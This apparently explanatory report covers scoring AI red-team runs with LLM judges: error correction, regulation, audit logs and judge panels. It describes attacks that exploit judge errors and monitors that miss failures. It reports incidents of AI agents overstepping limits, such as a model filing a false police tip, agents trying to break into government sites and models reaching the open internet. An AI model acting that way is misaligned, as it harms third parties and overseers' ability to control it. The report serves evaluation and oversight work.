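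Repeated tries can be a fair test, because a determined attacker can also try 392 times. The report has to state the number of tries, and a comparison has to use the same number on both sides.

The same calculation applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers from a perfectly safe target, and its errors are independent, 98% of the goals would show at least one "success" after 392 tries each. The true figure would be lower because real errors are not independent: a judge that handles one refusal correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. But a tester who makes enough attempts will still collect false alarms.

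*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs that attacks can exploit a judge's mistakes. One attack it tested makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly flat as the automated attacks refined their prompts. The attacks may have been getting better at producing answers that judges flag, although the researchers note that they studied only flagged answers, which were already fairly harmful at the start.

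They suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as a successful attack. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, one flagged answer means a 22% chance that the target really failed, and ten mean a 92% chance that it failed at least once. The gain will be smaller if the judge keeps making the same mistake about the same request.

The researchers corrected for false alarms by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the guardrail review, that gives 5.85% × 15.4%, or 0.9%. This removes the 495 false alarms but doesn't add the 10 harmful answers that the judge missed. The omission is minor if the judge catches 90% of harmful answers. If it caught 23%, as WildGuard did on the Chinese benchmark, the corrected rate would be less than a quarter of the true rate.

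### Working backwards

Turning the formula around corrects for both kinds of error:

**α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)**

For the guardrail review, the correction gives (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%, which is the true failure rate. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The result is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the bank used 4% instead of 5%, the formula would give a failure rate of 2.2%, more than twice as high. At 6%, it would give a negative failure rate, which is impossible. The bank can't know the false positive rate exactly. If its judge wrongly flagged 45 of 900 harmless answers in the calibration set, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.8% to 6.6%.

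Lee and colleagues therefore add a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Let p be the reported rate, n the number of outputs tested, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the calibration set. Apart from small adjustments for small samples, the standard error of the corrected rate is

**√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] ÷ (TPR − FPR)**

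The first term under the root comes from testing a limited number of outputs. The second and third come from labelling a limited number of harmless and harmful ones. Everything is divided by TPR − FPR, so a judge that barely distinguishes harmful from harmless answers gives a very uncertain result.

Suppose the calibration set for the guardrail review contains 900 harmless and 100 harmful answers. The corrected rate is then about 1%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 2.7%. About 90% of the variance comes from the second term, the uncertainty about the false positive rate. Labelling more harmless answers would therefore narrow the interval, but testing another 10,000 outputs would hardly change it.

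Without the correction, the interval around the reported 5.85% would run from about 5.4% to 6.3%. It would look far more precise than the corrected interval, but it wouldn't contain the true rate.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Their 95% intervals contained the true result in 95% to 99% of trials, so they met their stated level, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

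#### Is the judge worth using at all?

People have to label a calibration set anyway, so a bank could instead have them label a random sample of the answers and ignore the judge. If they checked 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and found 10 harmful ones, the estimated failure rate would be 1%, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. This interval is about half as wide as the one from the judge's 10,000 verdicts and a calibration set of the same size.

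This holds beyond the example. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected judge has an advantage over human labels alone only if the judge is accurate, and that the advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on the Chatbot Arena data, though even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons.

A bank that wants to know how often its live chatbot breaks the policy may therefore get a better estimate by having people mark a random sample of answers. The judge is still useful for finding failures. The 585 answers it flags include 90 of the 100 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of 585 would include about six.

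A newer method called PPI++ combines the two. It starts from the share of harmful answers that people found in their sample and adjusts it using the judge:

**estimate = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)**

Suppose people find 1% of the sample harmful, and the judge flags 6.5% of the sample but only 5.85% of all the answers. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate. The size of the correction depends on a weight, λ, which reflects how informative the judge is. Here λ would be about 0.15, which would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.9%. If the judge were useless, λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

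In this example, adding the 10,000 verdicts would narrow the confidence interval based on the human labels by less than 10%. If half of the answers were harmful, the verdicts would narrow it by about 40%. PPI++ is therefore more useful for red-team runs with many failures than for runs with few.

The inverted formula works even if the calibration set and the test contain different shares of harmful answers, as long as the judge's true and false positive rates are the same in both. PPI++ needs a labelled sample that resembles the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues simulated a test with a true rate of 50% and varied the calibration set's rate from 25% to 75%. The inverted formula stayed accurate, but the simpler method on which PPI++ builds did not. A bank that has deliberately filled its calibration set with harmful answers should use the inverted formula, and one that has labelled a random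 sample can use PPI++.

In an adaptive run, the judge influences which tests are included, and neither method can undo that. The calibration answers should also come from the same kind of attack on the same target, because error rates measured on ordinary customer chats may not hold for red-team output.

### When the correction makes things worse

Labelling is expensive, so a bank may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every chatbot it tests. This can make comparisons between chatbots less accurate. Suppose the bank measures the judge on system A from the earlier example, where its true positive rate is 76% and its false positive rate is 16%, and applies these figures to both systems. System A's corrected rate is 50%, which is right, but system B's is (60% − 16%) ÷ (76% − 16%), or 73%. The correction has increased a false difference of 14 points to 23.

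*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. An LLM judge marked exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as correct or incorrect. Fiedler knew the right answers and could compare each method's estimate with the true difference in accuracy. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The judge for these results was Mistral Large.

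| Method | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

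In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Both intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the difference, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

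The judge was poor at marking Gemma's biology answers. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J was 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The inverted formula divides by J, so a value near zero magnifies every small error.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any comparison. These figures would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, but in mathematics they looked acceptable even though the shared correction still indicated, with high confidence, a difference between two practically equal models.

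Equal values of J aren't enough to justify sharing error rates between systems. J is 0.6 for both systems A and B, yet sharing the error rates still adds nine points to the false gap. A bank should compare the true positive rates and the false positive rates separately, which would reveal the problem.

All of this evidence comes from marking exam answers, and nobody seems to have published the same comparison for safety verdicts. But the arithmetic is the same for both, and the results on attack output give no reason to expect judges' errors to be more uniform there.

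If the judge is weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable result. A bank comparing its spring and autumn chatbots, for example, would label answers from both versions. If the corrected intervals overlap heavily, the bank can say that it found no clear change, but not that the new version is safer.

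## What evidence do rules and auditors ask for?

A bank still has to show somebody its corrected failure rate and the interval around it, and as of December 2026 the rules on what evidence that person should accept are unsettled. The EU's detailed duties are law but mostly don't apply yet, US guidance on bank models leaves out generative AI, and the US government's agreement with AI companies is voluntary. No rule described here bars a company from using an LLM judge, but a company that does has to show why anybody should believe the judge's verdicts.

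### The EU AI Act

The Act's strictest rules on evidence cover "high-risk" systems. These systems include software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy, but not a chatbot that gives general information about savings products. If the bank let that chatbot help decide who gets a loan, these rules would probably apply.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system has to log events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. This applies to the system in use, not to the red-team run before launch. A judge that acts as the live guardrail would be part of the system, so its decisions would presumably belong in the log. Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. A company could therefore record every verdict but leave out the judge's version and instructions, which an auditor would need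 to run the same judge again.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum figure and doesn't specify who or what grades the answers, so a provider could rely on an LLM judge. The judge's mistakes would then affect the stated accuracy and can make the system look better or worse than it is.

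The provider also has to keep technical documentation describing the testing procedures, test data and metrics, including test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An LLM can run the tests and draft the report, but a person has to sign it. For credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an authority can ask for the documents afterwards. If the provider is a bank, that authority is normally its financial supervisor.

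These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). For the listed uses, including credit scoring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Other high-risk systems, such as AI built into regulated products, have until 2028. The same law gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

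Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). The AI Office can ask to see the results. An LLM judge's verdicts can form part of this evidence, though an adaptive search that takes a different path each time is hard to call "standardised".

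This duty falls on the model's developer, not on a bank that builds a chatbot with it. The developer's tests are also about large-scale dangers, so they would provide little evidence about whether the chatbot gives tailored investment advice.

### US guidance for banks

SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance from US bank supervisors, called for validation with some independence from the people who built the model, and for a comparison of the model's outputs with actual outcomes. It also called for evidence from vendors about how their products worked and how they had tested them.

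In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the main ideas but leaves more decisions to each bank. Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year, whereas the timing can now vary with the model and its use. The quality of a validation also now depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on the reviewers' position in the organisation. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

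A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The regulators consider both too new and fast-changing to cover, and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. According to a critical article in American Banker (2026), bankers now have to sort out many of the difficult questions themselves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in April that they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

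Bank examiners are already asking banks about guardrails, human oversight and vendors, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, which carries a Reuters story from June. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October examiners also wanted to know whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. Both stories rely on unnamed sources.

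In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. It uses the government's new official term for AI, "Super Intelligence". One of its six parts, "Assurance", concerns evidence that controls continue to work, and includes testing, auditability, vendors and independent challenge. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) says banks should consider keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, but stresses that the framework creates no new requirements.

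The framework bases the strength of a bank's controls on the consequences of a failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. By that standard, a judge that blocks answers to customers needs more checking than the same judge used to look for ideas in an early red-team run. A judge whose score determines whether a product may launch probably needs nearly as much checking as one that blocks answers, even though customers don't see its verdicts.

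### Is a judge itself a model?

A bank may need to validate its judge as well as its chatbot. The revised US guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A confidence of 0.9 or a failure rate of 4% is arguably such an estimate, but a bare verdict of "harmful" fits the definition less easily.

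The footnote excludes generative AI from the guidance, so the guidance doesn't cover an LLM judge. A simple classifier that returns a probability of harm, like the one that marked half a million chatbot replies in 2022, could still count as a model because the exclusion doesn't apply to non-generative AI. A bank that replaced this classifier with a much larger and less predictable LLM would move its judge out of the guidance, but that can't be a good reason to check the LLM less carefully.

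British supervisors define a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued a supervisory statement, SS1/23, that took effect in May 2024. It counts a method as a model even if the output is qualitative, so a judge that produces a verdict and a rationale would seem to qualify. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to validate models independently, hold vendors' models to the same standard as their own, and make a named senior manager accountable. These expectations are not statutory rules, but the PRA supervises banks against them. If the invented bank, which holds its customers' savings in pounds, falls within the statement's scope, its validators have a good case for adding the judge to their list of models.

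The US guidance usefully describes what validating an LLM judge would involve, even where it doesn't apply. Its main components are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring, all of which are difficult to apply to a judge.

Conceptual soundness means that a model's design makes sense. For a credit model, a validator can examine why income or past defaults should predict repayment. For an LLM judge, the validator can read the instructions and the policy but has no comparable way to examine how the model applies them. The guidance accepts that comparing a model with other models may sometimes be more practical than studying its theory, but this works less well for judges that share training data.

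Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If a credit model predicts that a borrower will repay, the bank eventually finds out whether the borrower did. But the bank won't learn from later events whether the remark about the cautious fund was tailored advice, unless a customer complains or a court rules on it. It has to rely on labels from its lawyers, who may disagree. For a judge model, a calibration set is therefore the closest substitute for outcomes analysis.

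The bank has to keep monitoring a hosted judge because it can change without any action by the bank. The guidance describes validating a vendor's product and checking that it remains accurate as sound practice, even though the vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. It also expects banks that customise a vendor's model to document and evaluate the changes. The instructions and policy that the bank gives its judge are a customisation, so the bank should document and evaluate any rewording of them.

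Two further ideas in the guidance fit LLM-run tests closely. Banks should consider "aggregate" risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data or assumptions, such as a chatbot, a guardrail and a judge from one model family. Banks also need "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts with enough standing to get something changed. A second LLM can supply material for an effective challenge, but a person has to make it. The six LLMs that reviewed the verdicts in the CART study, for example, could disagree with them but had no power to delay a launch.

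### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's guidance on testing AI applies beyond banking. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools, to record how far results hold outside the test conditions, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. A judge is a testing tool, so a company that follows the framework should document it too. In January 2026 NIST also published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. Following either document is voluntary, and companies need not send the resulting records to a regulator. The records are often read by customers and auditors who want to know whether a company followed a recognised method.

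AI companies have begun to give similar advice. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that Anthropic recommended, in a November 2026 research post, checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test settings so that others can reproduce the results. The advice is not binding, but a bank that buys an AI judge can fairly ask its supplier for all three.

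### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for the most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
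- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting it into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the same date.

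The Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two auditors may therefore use different LLM judges. The choice of models substantially changed the failure rate in the CART experiments, so readers won't be able to compare one company's audit with another's unless the companies agree on methods, which they have promised to discuss.

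Auditors will have to examine AI monitors as well as use them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on the automated monitoring of how people use Claude inside the company and on tests of that monitoring. An auditor would most want to know how many incidents the monitor misses.

In a section of the same report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. The model might well find real mistakes, but judges tend to overlook their own failures, and a bank supervisor would not consider a model independent of the company that trained and instructed it.

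### What METR saw

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has done an external review of parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. The reviewers based their review only on the internal version of the report and call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

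Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection because a finding of low risk is hardly evidence if the method would have produced it either way. A bank has the same problem when its judge finds no failures but nobody has measured how many it misses.

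The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A compliance officer who receives a supplier's summary therefore has good reason to ask what the full report contains.

METR had much more access for its next review. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access, and linked this to its promises under the Accord. It also said it can't publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

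METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

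Under this arrangement, readers can see where the gaps are but not what was left out. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a related report on the speed of the company's research, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence. An Anthropic co-founder said the evidence could have helped competitors. METR also needs the company's permission for access, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records.

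Better access wouldn't solve every problem. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute. The paper also argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A bank's task is easier in this respect, because an outsider can test a claim such as "Our chatbot gives tailored advice in fewer than 1% of customer chats" with a written policy, a random sample and a few qualified people.

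### Requirements and weak points

| What a company should show | Status in December 2026 | Weakness of LLM-run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system's operation (EU AI Act, Article 12) | Law; applies to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027 | A log can record verdicts without the judge's version or instructions |
| Stated accuracy (Article 15) | As above | The judge's errors distort the figure, and may differ between systems |
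| Measures against poisoned training data (Article 15) | As above | The buyer usually can't inspect the judge's training data, and a small calibration set will probably miss a rare trigger |
| Documented adversarial testing (Article 55) | Binding on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | An adaptive search may barely test some risks, and a second run takes another path |
| Effective challenge (US model-risk guidance) | Not enforceable; excludes generative AI | A second LLM may share the first one's mistakes and can't order changes |
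| Comparison with real outcomes (US model-risk guidance) | As above | Usually no later event confirms a verdict, so people have to label the answers |
| Ongoing checks of vendor models (US model-risk guidance) | As above | The supplier can update a hosted judge between tests |
| Records that allow reconstruction of significant AI actions (OCC framework) | Guide for examiners; no new duties | The same input can produce a different verdict, and the rationale may not give the real reason |
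| Independent validation, including of models with qualitative output (PRA) | Supervisory expectation for banks with approved capital models | The judge may apply its own definition of harm instead of the bank's policy |
| Documented test sets, metrics and tools (NIST) | Voluntary | Public test items may have been in the judge's training data |
| External assessment of controls (White House Accord) | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 | With no common method, the choice of red-team model and judge can decide the result |

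## Which practices make these tests easier to audit?

None of these rules lists everything a bank should store about a single verdict, so the bank has to decide for itself. A good record lets an outsider rerun the judge on the same material and have a person mark the answer under the same policy. For the answer about the two funds, the bank would need to keep the following.

| What to store | Why an outsider needs it |
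|---|---|
| The judge's exact model version and the date of the request | Suppliers can reuse one name for successive models |
| All settings, including defaults | Temperature and similar settings affect the verdict |
| The judge's full instructions, as sent | Small changes in wording can change verdicts |
| The policy text in force that day | The bank may have changed its definition of tailored advice |
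| The customer's message, the chatbot's answer and any documents the chatbot used | A person has to see what the judge saw |
| The judge's raw reply, verdict, confidence and rationale | Software may have misread the reply |
| Requests that failed or returned no verdict | Leaving them out can change the failure rate |
| The human reviewer's name, label and reasons, and whether they saw the verdict first | Seeing it may have influenced them |

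Researchers often lose some of these details. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) logged its judges as "opus-4-6" and "gpt-4.1", but the researchers don't know which versions those names referred to at the time. They also left the temperature unset, so the providers' defaults applied, and they haven't verified what those were.

A service that passes requests on to the judge can hide settings too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), three of the four judges ran through a service that set the temperature and seed without reporting them. When the researchers resent prompts, those judges changed between 7 and 12 of their 1,152 scores. The fourth judge, which ran at temperature zero without that service, changed none. The changes may not all be random, because most of the earlier replies came from a slightly different form of request. None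 of the changes affected a conclusion. The researchers had kept the raw replies, so they could confirm that every stored score was correct.

Some records let a reader check the calculations but not reproduce the verdicts. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) comes with a record of every verdict and a script that recomputes all 1,642 scores. The researchers withhold the judge's configurations and prompts, although they say readers can reconstruct the configurations from public sources.

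Software can do much of the record-keeping. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, describe a free tool that saves the command, configuration, software versions and individual verdicts for every run. They warn that suppliers can update closed judges without notice or retire them, as OpenAI is doing with GPT-4o. An auditor can't rerun a judge that no longer exists, even with a perfect record, so a bank that may need to repeat verdicts years later should use an open model and keep a copy.

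The record should also cover versions of the judge that the bank or its supplier tried and rejected. *LLJ Cards* includes questions about which models, prompts and settings the developers tested, whether they changed the criteria along the way, and why they stopped. If a supplier tries 12 sets of instructions and keeps the one with the lowest failure rate, the result could be misleading even if the final run is perfectly documented.

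### Showing that nobody changed the log

A complete log is weak evidence if somebody could have edited it afterwards. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes linking the records with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

Each record stores the previous record's hash and its own hash, which the software computes from the record's content and the previous hash. If somebody changes the verdict in record 12 from "harmful" to "harmless", the record's hash no longer matches its content. Correcting that hash breaks the link to record 13, so the person would have to recompute every later hash as well.

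Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite all of it, including the hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents, points out that only a copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere, would reveal this. Internal audit could keep that copy, which would also show whether anybody had deleted the newest records. But the hashes can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

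Ojewale and colleagues want the log to include people's decisions as well as technical events. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to work out which version was running and who approved it. Their log would record approvals, exceptions to normal controls and formal statements, each with a named person and a reason. For a red-team run, it could record who approved the judge's instructions and who decided that a 4% failure rate was acceptable.

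Approval of a test plan is most useful before the run starts. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns a written request into a test plan that a person can edit or approve. A compliance officer reviewing the plan could notice that it has no category for regulated financial advice.

There is better evidence that companies can build such logs than that the logs help investigators. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small working program and described how it would help in two invented cases. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested a similar log on simulated failures, using questions the researchers wrote themselves. A log also shows the order of events but doesn't establish what caused them. If the failure rate fell after the bank reworded its policy, the log alone wouldn't show that the new wording was responsible.

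### The privacy cost

Repeating a verdict requires the full text, which for a live chatbot may include a customer's age, savings or health. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing as little personal text as possible in the log and keeping fuller records under stricter access controls. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) also advises against putting sensitive text directly into permanent records, but acknowledges that it does not fully solve the confidentiality problem.

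One solution is to encrypt the text and later destroy the key. In *aiAuthZ*, the hashes don't depend on the encrypted text, so an auditor can still check the log after the text becomes unreadable. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps data, and whether the remaining details could still identify someone.

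Once the bank erases the text of a chat, an auditor can confirm that the judge passed an answer on a certain date, but nobody can regrade it. The bank should therefore have people review a sample of live chats before erasing them. Red-team runs raise fewer privacy problems because the customers are usually invented, so the bank can keep the full text for longer.

### Records that nobody reads

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

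Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic found the incident by reviewing stored transcripts. It therefore already had the evidence, and more detailed logs would not have helped much unless somebody had checked them sooner.

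In an earlier review, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. People can't read that many transcripts, so software has to do the first search, and auditors need to measure what it misses, just as they do for a judge.

A log can also stop recording without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking of dangerous exchanges and the logging of flagged ones on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. The safeguards didn't run on that traffic from May 2025 until April 2026.

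A bank can reduce both risks by naming the person who reviews the log and setting a deadline for each review. It can also send a known violation through the guardrail every week and check that a record appears.

### Sampling the answers that the judge passed

Reviewers who read only flagged answers will never find a false negative, meaning a harmful answer that the judge passed, so they also need to read a random sample of passed answers. Suppose they read 300 and find no harmful ones. If 1% of passed answers were harmful, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the passed answers are harmful.

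That still allows about 100 harmful answers in 10,000 passes. For samples with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size:

| Passed answers checked, none harmful | Upper limit on the share that are harmful | Possible misses in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If the reviewers find one harmful answer among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

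This percentage is a share of the answers the judge passed, not of all harmful answers, so it is not the false negative rate. In the earlier guardrail review, the judge correctly flagged 90 harmful answers and passed 9,415 answers in total. If a sample of 300 passes contained no harmful answers, there could still be up to about 94 among all the passes. The sample alone therefore couldn't rule out that the judge had caught only 90 of 184 harmful answers, or about half, although it actually caught 90%. A clean sample can show that harmful answers are rare among the passes without showing that the judge is good at finding them.

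The calculation is valid only if the sample is random and reviewers recognise every harmful answer. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 300 answers rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Reviewers may find more misses by also checking passes where the judge had low confidence or a second judge disagreed. The bank should count these passes separately because they aren't typical of all passes.

### When reviewers disagree

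Qualified people can disagree about the same answer. Lushtaku and colleagues relabelled 200 comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers, in English and French, and obtained a kappa of 0.2, not far above chance. The best judge in their English test scored 0.17, which is low but close to the human result.

People can agree much more often when they have relevant training and a clear question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used two specialists for the pairs of answers about child sexual abuse in their study, and the specialists agreed on 97% of the pairs. Background also affects the labels. *LLJ Cards* cites a study in which people familiar with gang-related activity labelled posts very differently from people who were not.

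The bank should have two lawyers label each calibration answer separately, and keep both labels even after a third person settles the disagreements. If the lawyers agree on only 85% of answers, a judge model that matches the final label 95% of the time may have learned one lawyer's habits. Frequent disagreement about the same kind of answer also suggests that the policy is unclear, which replacing the judge model won't fix.

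### Do several judges work better than one?

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes if its members make different ones. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the panel does no better than one judge. On difficult answers where each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35%, even if their errors are independent.

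Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels. One contained the larger models from each family, and another contained the smaller models. They chose Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B for the third, partly because some of these models' biases pointed in opposite directions. For example, Sonnet tended to favour the second answer and Llama the first.

The panels agreed with people on 70% or 71% of comparisons, and the best single judge on 71%. The main gain came from the third panel, which was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than the individual judges. It still favoured apologies, presumably because Sonnet and Llama both do and could outvote Command R Plus. The panel of smaller models reached 70%, although none of its members exceeded 69% alone, so a panel may get good results from cheaper models.

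*A Coin Flip for Safety* found no such benefit when it combined specialised judges on the results of attacks. Averaging their scores did not produce a clear relationship with human ratings. The researchers also measured agreement with the formula

**S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

where p is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. S is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. For some of the harmful requests, S was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong.

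In another test of how much the judges' errors overlapped, three judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all answers were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been about the same on both sets of answers.

The two studies differ mainly in the mistakes their judges made. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant could choose judges with opposing biases. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, another judge had already flagged every answer, so the harmless answers were the kind that mislead judges. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the panel shares. The studies agree more than they seem to, since even the successful panel matched human labels no more often than the best single judge.

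A bank that uses a panel should store each judge's verdict, not just the majority verdict. Split votes are good candidates for human review, but reviewers still have to sample the unanimous passes.

### Rules, checklists and programs

A fixed rule is the easiest kind of judge to explain. For example, the bank could flag every answer that names one of its funds and contains "recommend" or "you should". An auditor can read the rule, and it always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it would miss the chatbot's statement that the cautious fund was "the better fit", and it would flag a harmless answer such as "We cannot recommend the cautious fund".

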